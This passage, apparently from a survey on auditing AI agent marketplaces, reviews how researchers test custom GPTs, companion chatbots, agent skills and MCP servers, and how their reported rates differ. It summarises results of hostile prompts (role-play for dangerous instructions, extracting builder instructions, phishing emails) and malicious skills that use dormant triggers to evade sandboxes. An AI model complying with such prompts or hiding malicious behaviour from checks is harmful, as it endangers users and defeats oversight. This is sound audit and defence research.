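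Auditors therefore also use dynamic analysis, which means judging an agent by running it or talking to it.

### Talking to a GPT

Shen and colleagues wrote a browser extension that opens a GPT's page, sends a prompt, and records the reply and messages hidden from users, such as calls to outside services. They used it to send the suggested opening prompts for the 1,314 misused GPTs that had them, producing 4,579 conversations. GPT-4 then judged whether each reply answered the request.

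| Forbidden scenario | Answered, no tools | Answered, OpenAI's built-in tools | Answered, external API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 77.2% | 82.2% | 100% |
| Pornography | 77.5% | 79.5% | 100% |
| Fraud | 58.8% | 72.0% | 66.7% |
| Economic harm | 77.0% | 92.4% | 64.3% |
| Conversations in all scenarios | 3,366 | 1,160 | 49 |

GPTs that called an external API answered more often than those without tools in three of these four scenarios. One likely reason is that the outside service can supply the forbidden content, so the model doesn't have to write it. For example, one GPT displayed material from a Japanese seller of adult videos whose website is accessible only in Japan. The figure for economic harm was low mostly because connections to the outside services failed, so it doesn't show that those GPTs were safer.

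The evidence on external APIs is limited because the 49 conversations involved only 22 GPTs. If these were spread evenly over the four scenarios, each scenario would have about 12 conversations across five or six GPTs. If the true answer rate were 77%, as for GPTs without tools, five or six independent attempts would all succeed about a quarter of the time.

The builders wrote the prompts themselves, so this test shows whether a GPT does what it advertises. It can't detect violations by a GPT whose suggested prompts are harmless. Answering a prompt isn't always a violation either. GPTs in the "government decisions" scenario answered 94% of their prompts, but the replies scored only 2.9 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5.

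The estimate that sending every GPT one prompt would take four to six years fits a single account better than the team's four. OpenAI allowed each paid account 40 prompts every three hours, or 320 a day. At that rate, working day and night, one account would have needed about 6.5 years to send 755,297 prompts, and four accounts about 1.6 years. With five prompts per GPT, the four accounts would have needed about eight years.

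Money is a much smaller obstacle than OpenAI's message limit. In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, the model fees for writing the prompts and judging the replies came to $10.06 for 782 GPTs, or about 1.3 cents each. At that rate, testing all 755,297 would take just under $10,000 in fees. OpenAI could presumably test its own store without the message limit.

### Asking the base model the same questions

When a GPT gives a forbidden answer, the builder's instructions may be responsible, or the underlying model might have given the same answer without them. An auditor can find out by sending the same request to the unmodified model, known as the base model.

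*Towards Safer Chatbots* tested custom GPTs against three of OpenAI's rules, on romantic companionship, privacy and academic dishonesty. The researchers searched the GPT Store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework". For each GPT they found, GPT-4o wrote five direct requests based on the GPT's title and description, then judged the replies. A GPT failed if even one reply broke the relevant rule. Of 782 GPTs, 459 (58.7%) failed. The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones.

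The 58.7% is not a rate for the GPT Store, because it depends on how many GPTs of each kind the searches returned. It also depends on the number of requests. If each reply has a probability p of breaking a rule, and the replies are independent, the chance that a GPT fails at least one of k requests is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a p of 10%, one request would catch 10% of GPTs and five would catch 41%.

The researchers then sent the same requests to ChatGPT running GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They managed to repeat 688 of the 782 sets. The results for GPT-4 were:

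| | GPT-4 also failed | GPT-4 passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT failed | 348 | 34 | 382 |
| Custom GPT passed | 14 | 292 | 306 |
| Total | 362 | 326 | 688 |

The custom GPTs failed 55.5% of the time, only 2.9 percentage points more than GPT-4, which failed 52.6% of the time. The results for GPT-4o were almost the same.

In 348 of the 382 failures (91%), GPT-4 without customization also failed. Without this control, an auditor would blame builders for all 382. If OpenAI removed a GPT that writes homework essays, a student could ask ChatGPT for the essay instead. OpenAI would have to change the model to prevent most of these answers.

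Customization probably made things slightly worse. If it had no effect, the 48 disagreements in the table would split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 34 to 14 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

The control also doesn't show that the 348 GPTs followed the rules. OpenAI banned GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", so a virtual girlfriend breaks the rule even if ChatGPT would comply with the same request. A pass-or-fail verdict hides differences of degree as well. Several romantic GPTs consistently adopted a romantic persona or linked to outside companion services, which the base models did not do.

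### What "95% poorly protected" measures

*Towards Safer Chatbots* used plain requests for its main results. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* used seven prompts designed to trick a GPT into misbehaving, and concluded that over 95% of custom GPTs lacked adequate protection. The researchers also tried the prompts on eight of OpenAI's own models.

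| Aim of the hostile prompt | Custom GPTs that failed | OpenAI models that failed (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Get dangerous instructions through role-play | 96.5% | 4 |
| Reveal the builder's instructions | 92.9% | 0 |
| Write a phishing email | 91.2% | 0 |
| Write a message that tricks someone out of a password | 80.1% | 0 |
| Write malicious code as part of a story | 69.5% | 2 |
| Get forbidden information through reverse psychology | 51.4% | 4 |
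| Adopt a persona without rules | 6.0% | 1 |

These rates show how easily a user with bad intentions could misuse a GPT. They don't show that 95% of GPTs are malicious, or that someone who asks one for a recipe is in danger. To estimate how often harm occurs in real use, an auditor also needs to know how often people make such requests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes this calculation:

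calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real conversations with such a request

If one conversation in 10,000 asks for a phishing email and GPTs comply 91% of the time, about 0.009% of conversations produce one. That is far lower than 91%, but it could still be a lot of phishing emails in a store with millions of users.

The sample is also smaller than it looks. The study describes 14,904 GPTs, but the counts behind its percentages add up to 4,648. The researchers tested the GPTs in seven categories, but only 200 from "Other" and 200 with no category, although those two groups made up over 70% of the 14,904. Weighting the groups by size barely changes the role-play result, but lowers the rate for password-stealing messages from 80% to roughly 63%. (Even this is approximate, because only 50 of each 200 were a random selection.)

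The 688 matched sets are better evidence of how much customization matters, at least for direct requests, than the comparison with OpenAI's models. That comparison seems to contradict *Towards Safer Chatbots*, since none of the eight models wrote the phishing email, while 91% of the custom GPTs did. Customization may remove an important protection, as a model can resist direct requests and tricks to different degrees. But the study that made the comparison reports only one verdict per model and prompt. GPT-4, for example, adopted the persona without rules, while 94% of the custom GPTs did not, even though those that named their model said it was GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo.

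### Companion characters

The gap is much larger on platforms for user-written characters. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2025) tested 16 popular platforms with 5,000 questions in 16 safety categories. On average, 65.1% of the platforms' replies were unsafe, compared with 17.7% for the baselines.

It isn't clear how much of this gap the characters cause. A platform may use a less cautious model than the baselines, or weaker filters, and its characters would then do worse regardless of what their creators wrote. Separating these effects would require testing each platform's model without a character, which outsiders usually can't do.

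*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) simulated conversations with users in crisis, at either an earlier stage ("ideation") or a later one ("planning"). It tested three Character.AI characters (a bully, a friend and a therapist), the companion app Replika and several general-purpose models. It ran ten trials for each combination of user, chatbot and stage, and counted a trial as highly harmful if it contained at least five warning signs.

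For the four companions, between 30% and 100% of trials were highly harmful at the ideation stage, and between 70% and 100% at the planning stage. But Grok, a general-purpose model, reached 100% for every simulated user at the planning stage. Gemini, GPT and Claude had lower rates. An auditor who tested only the companions might have concluded that only companions had the problem.

With ten trials, the individual rates are very rough. Seven harmful trials out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 89%.

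### Running skills in a sandbox

A conversation isn't enough to test a skill, because the damage may happen in the background while the agent gives a perfectly normal reply. The researchers in *Do Not Mention This to the User* therefore ran suspicious skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malware can't reach anything valuable. They narrowed down 98,380 skills in four steps:

1. They searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords, and had GPT-5.2 look for manipulative instructions. This left 4,287 candidates (4.4%).
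2. They ran the candidates in sandboxes containing fake passwords and keys, while recording network traffic and file access. Each skill ran three to five times with different inputs, within a limit of 60 seconds.
3. They picked out the 762 skills that did something suspicious, such as sending a fake key to an outside address.
4. Two researchers independently reviewed the logs and code of all 762, and confirmed 157 as malicious (other researchers later disputed some of these labels). Most of the other 605 were harmless tools that handle sensitive things, such as password managers.

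The process took about 72 hours on one server, so running skills in a sandbox is practical on a large scale. But the sandbox could only confirm malicious skills that the first step had flagged. If each step independently catches 80% of malicious skills, the two together catch only 64%.

The researchers report a precision of 99.6% on 300 test skills, but the test was easy. The 150 malicious skills came from the 157 they had already confirmed. The 150 benign ones came from skills without any suspicious patterns, so the test contained none of the 605 harmless skills that had looked suspicious in the sandbox, which are the most likely to cause false alarms. The researchers also replaced 12 of the benign skills because the two reviewers disagreed about them.

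The number of malicious skills the sandbox missed is much harder to estimate. The researchers reviewed a random 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and judged that 93.2% contained dormant triggers, code that waits for a condition the sandbox hadn't met, such as a certain date or the name of a company's live server. If that rate held for all the unconfirmed candidates and every skill with a dormant trigger were malware, there would be about 3,850 dormant malicious skills, nearly 25 times the number confirmed.

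That estimate is probably far too high. Most of the 605 skills that failed the final review were benign, so a random tenth of the candidates should have included at least 30 benign ones. Yet the researchers classified only about 20 of the 413 as legitimate tools. Ordinary software also often waits for a condition before it acts (a backup program may run only at night), so finding a trigger doesn't show that a skill is malicious.

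### Probing MCP servers on the internet

Auditors can't put remote MCP servers in a sandbox, so for *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) sent test requests to servers on the open internet. In July 2026, Padilla collected addresses from 11 sources and confirmed that 640 were MCP servers by sending each address the protocol's opening message. An automated tool called Corvus then tested 414 of them. After checking the results by hand, Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities, so at most about 16% of the tested servers had a confirmed vulnerability.

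The study found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard way of controlling who may use a service. Some of these servers used other protections, such as fixed passwords or API keys, so not all of them were open to everyone. In the scan of 21 July, 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools that anyone could call without credentials. Padilla states that the tests covered only servers reachable without authentication, which would make OAuth look rarer than it is among MCP servers in general.

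Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to let a caller run commands on the server without authentication. Padilla identified most of them from their names, descriptions and declared parameters, and sent nothing beyond harmless test commands. The count is therefore a more reliable measure of the tools' stated functions than of what an attacker could do with them.

Some flaws are difficult to prove when testing other people's live systems. One server had a tool that would fetch any web address. When Padilla gave it an internal address belonging to a cloud provider, the reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for an ordinary test. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but the attempt may have timed out. Finding out might have meant retrieving somebody's credentials, so Padilla stopped there. The server's maintainer later restricted the tool to approved sites.

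For similar reasons, Padilla skipped tests that could have knocked servers offline, and opened no more than three connections at once to any address on the big hosting platforms. Testing through a store's website can also break the store's terms of service. *Towards Safer Chatbots* acknowledges that automating ChatGPT's web interface broke OpenAI's terms.

Servers can also become unavailable before anyone finishes examining them. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) no longer responded as MCP servers three days later.

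### Errors that dynamic tests share

Short tests can miss behaviour that develops over a longer conversation. An AI companion might refuse a request at first but comply after the user has confided in it for half an hour. To get closer to real use, researchers have AI models play the users. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) used this method to collect 1,674 dialogues with Replika, with personas from groups at particular risk.

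In *CompanionSafe* (2026), an AI judge labels a whole dialogue unsafe if any of the character's replies is unsafe, even if later ones are fine. The rule is reasonable because a later apology doesn't undo dangerous advice. But longer dialogues have more chances to fail, so their failure rates aren't directly comparable with those for single replies.

Models can also give different answers to the same question. If an agent breaks a rule in 20% of its replies, one test will miss the problem 80% of the time, while ten independent tests will all miss it 11% of the time. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety in AI models, runs every prompt three times and averages the results.

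Updates to the underlying model can also distort comparisons between two tests of the same agent. On *CAREBench*, GPT-5.4 gave unacceptable answers to 58.0% of prompts, and its successor GPT-5.5 did significantly better. A custom GPT that switched from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 between tests might appear to have become much safer. An auditor who retests the base model on the same day as the custom agents can tell whether the improvement came from the model.

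Some agents misbehave only under particular conditions. The confirmed malicious skills included one that downloaded its harmful code only outside working hours on a company's live server, and two that waited for a codeword. The researchers could recognize these conditions because they also read the files, which they couldn't do with a remote server. Corvus checks whether a server secretly changes its tools by requesting its tool list twice, either 30 seconds apart or before and after using a tool, so it would miss a change the publisher makes the next day.

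AI judges make mistakes too. In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, GPT-4o agreed with a human reviewer on 97.5% of 40 replies, but with so small a sample, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 87% to almost 100%. Even small error rates matter when one bad reply is enough to fail a GPT. If the judge wrongly flagged 2.5% of acceptable replies, about 12% of GPTs that always followed the rules would fail a five-question test.

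Only 7.4% of cybersecurity GPTs failed, so the judge wrongly flagged at most about 1.5% of their acceptable replies, assuming its errors were independent. It may have done worse on romance GPTs, where it had to distinguish friendly language from overly affectionate language.

Human ratings aren't always reliable enough to check the judge against. Three of the researchers agreed well on replies to direct requests, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83. For requests disguised as fiction or role-play, their alpha was 0.13, little better than chance. The researchers therefore left disguised requests out of the main study, so its 58.7% failure rate doesn't cover the kind of prompt that worked on 96.5% of GPTs in the hostile tests.

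## Why audits of the same stores report different rates

Published rates for bad skills range from about 0.1% to more than 90%, although many of the audits covered the same stores within a few months of each other. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) confirmed 131 malicious skills among 134,934 from three marketplaces. In *SkillProbe*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported that over 90% of ClawHub's most popular skills failed their audit. They counted a skill as failing if the audit produced any finding, but the audit still approved about two thirds of those skills.

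Other audits fall in between. The security company Koi (2026) found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub, and *ClawdPwned* found 49 likely malicious ones among 2,556 in the same store. Snyk (2026), also a security company, scanned 3,984 skills from two stores, and *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 150,108 from seven. The table below also includes two studies by Liu and colleagues that Yang and colleagues cite. One looked for vulnerabilities, and the other is the sandbox study that confirmed 157 malicious skills.

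| Audit | Population | Date | What it counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 skills, two registries | Published January 2026 | At least one vulnerability | Rules and a language model | 26.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills, same two registries | January 2026 | Malicious | Sandbox, then human review | 157 (0.16%) |
| Koi | 2,857 skills, ClawHub | Early February 2026 | Malicious | Company's own audit | 341 (11.9%) |
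| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 skills, ClawHub | 2026 | Likely malicious | Check against a standard list of AI security risks | 49 (1.9%) |
| Snyk | 3,984 skills, ClawHub and skills.sh | 5 February 2026 | At least one security flaw | Company's own scan | 36.8% |
| Guo, Chen and colleagues | 2,500 most downloaded skills, ClawHub | 16 March 2026 | Any finding | Language model | 90.1% |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | 150,108 skills, seven registries | About March 2026 | Malicious | Detector, then human review | 400 (0.27%) |
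| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 skills, ClawHub | 31 May 2026 | "Malicious" verdict | ClawHub's automated review | 206 (0.31%) |
| Koc and colleagues | Same skills | 31 May 2026 | "Suspicious" verdict | ClawHub's automated review | 25,504 (37.8%) |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 skills, three marketplaces | 2026 | Malicious | Detector, then human review | 131 (0.10%) |
| Yang and colleagues | 84,560 skills, ClawHub | Published November 2026 | Advice not to install | NVIDIA's skillspector | 45.8% |

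Much of the spread comes from what the auditors counted. Audits that counted any weakness or warning report rates between 26% and 90%, while those that counted only malware report 12% or less. The three large audits that covered several stores and had people check suspicious skills agree fairly closely, with rates from 0.10% to 0.27%. All three rates are probably too low, because the reviewers checked only skills that a tool had flagged.

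### How 36.8% with a flaw became 36.8% malicious

People can easily misreport a count of weaknesses as a count of malware. *SoK*, a survey of research on agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), correctly reports Snyk's finding that 36.8% of skills had at least one security flaw, but later in the same case study it refers to ClawHub's "36.8% malicious-skill rate".

Snyk's figure covers skills from both ClawHub and skills.sh. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the flaws included API keys written into the files and careless handling of passwords. Only 13.4% of the skills had a critical flaw. Snyk's research summary, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues), reports 76 confirmed malicious payloads, which is 1.9% of the skills if each was in a different skill. The survey's second version of the figure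 is therefore about 19 times too high.

The mistake may have started with Snyk. As Holzbauer and colleagues cite it, the headline of Snyk's post includes "1467 Malicious Payloads", and 1,467 is 36.8% of 3,984. Wang, Wang and colleagues repeat 1,467 as the number of malicious payloads found on ClawHub. Holzbauer and colleagues make a similar mistake when they call the same 46.8% of ClawHub's skills "malicious" in one place and "suspicious" in another.

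### The date and the mix of stores

Koi found seven times as many malicious skills as *ClawdPwned* in a store of nearly the same size. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 335 of Koi's 341 came from a single campaign, later called ClawHavoc. *ClawdPwned* examined 301 fewer skills, so it may have collected its data before most of the campaign's uploads arrived or after ClawHub removed them. Different definitions of "malicious" could also explain the gap.

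Koi's own rate had fallen from 11.9% to 7.7% by 16 February. The number of malicious skills it had found had more than doubled, to 824, but ClawHub had grown faster, to over 10,700 skills. Bitdefender, another security company, got a rate higher than either, about 17%, for the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks.

An audit's overall rate depends just as much on how many skills it collects from each store. Wang, Wang and colleagues used the same detector and review process throughout, and confirmed 230 malicious skills among 37,858 from ClawHub (0.61%) but only seven among 30,789 from skills.sh (0.02%). These totals still include some duplicates. Their overall rate of 0.27% would have been higher if they had collected more skills from ClawHub and fewer from skills.sh, even if the rate within each store had stayed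 the same.

### Three scanners on the same skills

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on the same 67,453 ClawHub skills, which removed the differences in date and population. The scanners were VirusTotal, skillspector and ClawHub's own static analysis, which looks for risky patterns in text and code.

| Rule for counting a skill as bad | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three scanners flag it | 468 | 0.69% |
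| Static analysis flags it | 4,434 | 6.6% |
| VirusTotal flags it | 5,225 | 7.7% |
| At least two scanners flag it | 6,447 | 9.6% |
| skillspector flags it | 32,856 | 48.7% |
| At least one scanner flags it | 35,600 | 52.8% |

An auditor could report a rate from 0.69% to 52.8%, depending on which of these rules they chose. Of the skills with at least one flag, 81.9% had only one. All three scanners agreed on 468 skills, compared with about 167 expected by chance if they had flagged skills independently.

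The scanners look for different things, so their disagreement doesn't mean that they work badly. For example, a skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer received skillspector's highest risk score, 100, because it uses the login from the user's desktop app, but ClawHub's review rated it clean because the skill openly describes what it does. Requiring all three scanners to agree would be a poor way to find malware, since skillspector flagged only 14 of the 206 skills that ClawHub rated malicious.

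The 206 verdicts are also uncertain because in 50 cases no scanner had flagged the skill, and ClawHub's review (nearly always by the model GPT-5.5) relied on other evidence, such as where the skill came from. Some verdicts also concern policy more than theft. One skill judged malicious openly helps agents get past CAPTCHAs and bot detection, which websites may not want but which needn't harm the person who installs it.

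Holzbauer and colleagues found similar disagreement on skills.sh. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills. Of these, 8,402 (31%) were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 (0.12%) were flagged by all five.

Even a single scanner's rate can change a lot. Holzbauer and colleagues report that VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned by about March 2026, while Koc and colleagues found a rate of 7.7% at the end of May. The number of flagged skills rose only from 4,421 to 5,225, while the number of skills with results grew more than fivefold. The rates alone can't show whether the newer skills were much cleaner or whether VirusTotal or ClawHub had changed how the scan worked.

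### Checking flagged skills against their repositories

Many skills are part of a larger software project, and a command that looks alarming in a skill may be perfectly normal for the project. A skill that deletes cloud servers, for instance, makes sense in a repository for managing cloud servers. Holzbauer and colleagues tested how many warnings remain after someone takes the project into account:

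1. They selected skills that both Cisco's skill-scanner and a GPT-5.3 classifier had rated high-risk. This gave 8,153 pairs of a skill and a repository, since one skill can appear in several repositories.
2. They left out ClawHub, whose skills have no linked GitHub repository, and skills at the top level of a repository. They then drew 3,000 pairs at random and managed to download 2,887.
3. A language model read parts of the skill, the project's README and up to three other files. It judged whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project itself looked malicious.

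Only 15 of the 2,887 high-risk pairs tested (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The abstract's wording is "only 0.52% remain suspicious", which a reader could easily mistake for a share of all 238,180 skills in the study.

The result is good evidence that many warnings are false alarms, but it doesn't show that 99.48% of them are. The count of 15 includes only cases in which the skill fitted the project and the project looked suspicious, so it could miss a malicious skill that a thief had put in an innocent-looking project. Two researchers checked 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged them all benign, but a sample that small can't rule out a malicious share of about 15%. The study also left out ClawHub, where other audits had found the most malware.

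### Why detectors make mistakes

Yang and colleagues also examined why their six detectors made mistakes. They tested the detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills (1,477 in total, though the abstract says 1,147, apparently by mistake). Skill-vetter, which none of the hubs in the study uses, performed best overall. It is a set of instructions that turns a coding agent into a reviewer. With the model Qwen3.6, it missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the benign ones.

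ClawHub's own rule-based engine caught only 7.4% of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged none of the benign ones. Another rule-based tool, skillscan-security, caught 85% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged half of the benign ones.

Access to passwords, settings or other local data was the most common cause of false alarms, accounting for 36% of the findings that the researchers reviewed. One detector blocked a phone-call skill for sending an API key to the company that had issued it, which is how the skill logs in. Another 19% of the findings involved code that an attacker could exploit in theory, but the detector hadn't checked whether an attacker could reach it. Detectors also treated poor documentation as a sign of malice and flagged ordinary uses of words such as "system" and "policy".

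Rule-based detectors mostly missed malware because they had no rule for it or because the attack was written in plain English. Detectors with a language model more often detected the attack but let it through. In 151 of its 177 misses across three models, skill-vetter, one such detector, identified the harmful content but didn't treat it as grounds for blocking the skill. The usual reason was that the skill contained no executable code, even when it told the user to download and run some.

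Audit rates also depend heavily on the choice of model. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard caught 73% of the malicious skills from the study by Liu and colleagues with Qwen3.6, but under 10% with DeepSeek-V4. Guo, Chen and colleagues had eight models audit the same 20 popular skills, and the share rated "conditional", meaning a person should review them, ranged from 5% to 45% depending on the model.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the model. Yang and colleagues added instructions to skill-vetter's prompt about the mistakes they had found, then tested it on new skills. On one set of 150 benign skills, its average number of false alarms with GPT-5.4 fell from 66 to 9.

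Repeating the same scan can also produce different verdicts. Over three runs on the skills from the study by Liu and colleagues, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 64% of the skills and skillspector on 57%. The scanners' overall scores changed much less, because new mistakes largely replaced old ones. Two audits with the same scanner could therefore report similar rates but flag quite different skills.

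### How firm a confirmed count is

Human review doesn't completely settle which skills are malicious. Yang and colleagues upheld only 95 of the 157 "confirmed" malicious skills. Wang, Wang and colleagues could retrieve 57 of the 157 from their original repositories, and the public version of the original detector flagged six of those 57.

That detector also caught only nine of 100 malicious skills in their own benchmark. If it had been equally weak in the original study, the 95 upheld skills would imply about 1,060 malicious skills in the collection, or 1.1%. This estimate is very loose because the 100 test skills came from a different store and the detector's public version may differ from the original. But it shows that correcting for missed malware could raise the rate much more than removing the doubtful cases lowers it.

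Etteib and colleagues are unusually open about disagreements between reviewers. Two reviewers examined 359 flagged skills and classified 131 as malicious, 80 as security-testing tools and 27 as false alarms. They disagreed on the other 121. The reported precision of 83% counts only the malicious skills and the false alarms. Across all 359 skills, precision would be between 36%, if every disputed skill were harmless, and 70%, if every one were malicious.

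### A good detector in a store with little malware

Suppose a store has 100,000 skills and 160 of them are malicious, close to the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues reported. An auditor scans the store with skill-vetter, which has the same error rates as it did in the test.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 149 | 11 | 160 |
| Harmless | 6,290 | 93,550 | 99,840 |
| Total | 6,439 | 93,561 | 100,000 |

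The detector flags 6,439 skills, including 149 of the 160 malicious ones, so its precision is 2.3%. Someone who spent ten minutes on each flagged skill would need about 27 working weeks to review them all.

Half of the detector's flags would be correct only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 0.15% of harmless skills. A test with 591 harmless skills is too small to show that any detector is this accurate. Even ClawHub's own engine, which had no false alarms in the test, could have an actual false-alarm rate of up to 0.5% by the rule of three. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 500 skills in this store and find only 12 malicious ones, again a precision of about 2.3%.

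The error rates may also be different in a real store. Three studies tested Cisco's skill-scanner and got very different results:

| Test | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, with Qwen3.6 | 843 of 886 (95%) | 105 of 591 (18%) |
| Yang and colleagues, rules only | 320 of 886 (36%) | 71 of 591 (12%) |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues, with GPT-5.3-Codex | 93 of 97 (96%) | 22 of 94 (23%) |
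| Etteib and colleagues | 10 of 65 (15%) | 0 of 13 |

Etteib and colleagues describe the scanner as a keyword tool, so they probably ran it without a language model. They also drew their test skills from those flagged in their own study, which favours their own detector. Still, all 65 malicious skills came from real marketplaces, whereas researchers had built most of the malicious skills in the test by Yang and colleagues. A detector that does well on artificial attacks may do much worse on real ones.

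### Correcting a flagged rate

An auditor who knows a detector's error rates can try to work backwards from the share of skills it flags. That share is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

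prevalence = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the invented store, the flagged rate is 6.44%, the sensitivity 93.0% and the specificity 93.7%. The correction gives (0.0644 + 0.937 − 1) / (0.930 + 0.937 − 1), or 0.16%, which is the correct rate.

The prevalence estimate is this accurate only because the error rates are exactly right. The false-alarm rate of 6.3% comes from 37 mistakes on 589 benign skills, so its margin of error is about ±2 percentage points. If the auditor used 4.3% instead, the estimated prevalence would be 2.4%, or 15 times too high. With 8.3%, the estimate would be −2.2%.

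The estimate is negative whenever the flagged rate is lower than the assumed false-alarm rate, because the numerator is the flagged rate minus the false-alarm rate. For example, the detector by Wang, Wang and colleagues caught 92% of the malicious skills in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 5% of the benign ones. In the seven registries, it flagged 620 of 150,108 skills, or 0.41%. The correction gives a prevalence of −5.3%, even though the researchers had confirmed 400 malicious skills by hand.

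The false-alarm rate from the benchmark didn't hold in the registries, and reporting zero instead of −5.3% would hide that. At the benchmark's rate of 5%, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 7,500 skills, but only 220 of its flags went unconfirmed. The benign test skills were popular ones from ClawHub, which may be more elaborate than the average skill and therefore more likely to look suspicious.

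The correction can also produce an estimate that is far too high. Skillspector flagged 45.8% of the skills on ClawHub. Correcting that figure with the error rates Yang and colleagues measured for skillspector gives an estimate that between 33% and 82% of skills are malicious, depending on the model and settings. No audit that counted malware found a share close to that. Skillspector evidently flags harmless skills on ClawHub far more often than it flagged the benign skills in the test.

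The correction is more useful for common properties. If a detector with skill-vetter's error rates flagged 30% of skills for some weakness, the estimate would be 27%, and raising or lowering the false-alarm rate by two points would only change it to 26% or 29%. For something as rare as malware, checking skills by hand is more reliable.

### What a report must state

For readers to compare its rate with another, an audit report needs to describe its list and its sampling, as discussed earlier, and also include:

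- **The mix of stores:** the number of skills from each store, and how the auditors handled duplicates.
- **The verdict:** exactly what a skill had to do, or which label it had to receive, to enter the count. Separate totals for "vulnerable", "suspicious" and "malicious" let readers choose the one they need.
- **The detector:** its version, settings, model, prompt and threshold, and the number of runs. "We used Cisco's scanner" could mean a tool that catches 95% of malicious skills or one that catches 36%.
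- **The review:** how many flagged and unflagged skills people checked, and how many cases they couldn't agree on.
- **The error rates:** the counts behind them and the source of the test skills, preferably a random sample from the same store.
- **The skills themselves:** a list of identifiers and verdicts, with saved copies where possible, so that others can check them after the originals disappear.

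A single sentence stating the sample, the date and what was counted can prevent the worst misunderstandings. Snyk could have written, "Of 3,984 skills on ClawHub and skills.sh on 5 February 2026, 36.8% had at least one security flaw, and we confirmed 76 malicious payloads."

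## Repeating the crawl to track changes and removals

A single crawl describes a store on one day. An auditor who repeats it can also see which listings are new, which have changed, which have disappeared or come back, and how fast the store is growing. But she sees the store only on crawl days, so she has to infer what happened in between.

Shen and colleagues ran their crawler, GPTracker, every two weeks from March to October 2024. They could date new GPTs exactly because each GPT's metadata include its creation date. The number of new GPTs peaked when OpenAI introduced GPTs in November 2023 and again when the GPT Store opened in January 2024, then slowed.

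Edits were harder to date. OpenAI shows only the date of a GPT's latest edit, so if a builder edits a GPT on days 3 and 12 after a crawl, the next crawl records only the day 12 edit. The recorded edits therefore cluster around the crawl days. Comparing saved copies from two crawls shows what changed, but not how many edits the builder made.

Removal dates are the least precise. If a GPT was available in one round and not in the next, GPTracker records the date of the later round as the removal date, which can be up to two weeks too late. A GPT can also come back, for instance if its builder makes it private for a month. An auditor should therefore keep visiting the pages of missing GPTs for several rounds before counting them as permanently removed. She won't notice a disappearance if the GPT returns before the next crawl.

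### What happened to 1,804 reported GPTs

On 11 September 2024, Shen and colleagues gave OpenAI a list of 1,804 GPTs that they had classified as misused. By the next round, on 25 September, 1,316 of them (73%) were gone. This was the largest removal of misused GPTs in their data, and removals in the other rounds were roughly steady. More of the reported GPTs disappeared gradually in later rounds.

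The report very probably caused most of the removals, although there was no comparison group of unreported misused GPTs. In the random sample from Beetrove described earlier, 11% of GPTs had become inaccessible since the dataset's original crawl. Even if 11% of the reported GPTs would have disappeared within those two weeks anyway, that would explain only about 198 of the 1,316 removals.

We know less about how quickly OpenAI acted. More than half of the GPTs were gone by day 14, so the median time to removal was under two weeks. But the crawl would have found the same thing whether OpenAI removed all 1,316 on the first day or about 9% of those remaining each day. We also don't know why 488 GPTs were still there. OpenAI may not have reached them yet, or may have decided that they didn't break its rules.

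Shen and colleagues found only five builders who made a new misused GPT after losing an old one. One of them created a GPT on 31 May 2024 called "Vortex GPT", with "JAILBROKEN" added to the name. It disappeared between the rounds of 17 and 31 July, and the builder published a new version without that word on 3 August, between three and 17 days after the disappearance.

The count of five is probably too low. The researchers looked for GPTs created after the recorded removal date of an earlier one. If a builder lost a GPT on 20 July and replaced it on 21 July, they would have missed the replacement, because the recorded removal date would be 31 July. They would also have missed anyone who came back with a second account. The largest wave of removals came only four weeks before the last crawl, which left little time to see who would return.

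### Listings that come and go between crawls

Some listings never appear in the data because the store removes them too quickly. If a listing is online for d days and the crawls are T days apart, with d less than T, the chance that a crawl falls within those d days is:

d / T

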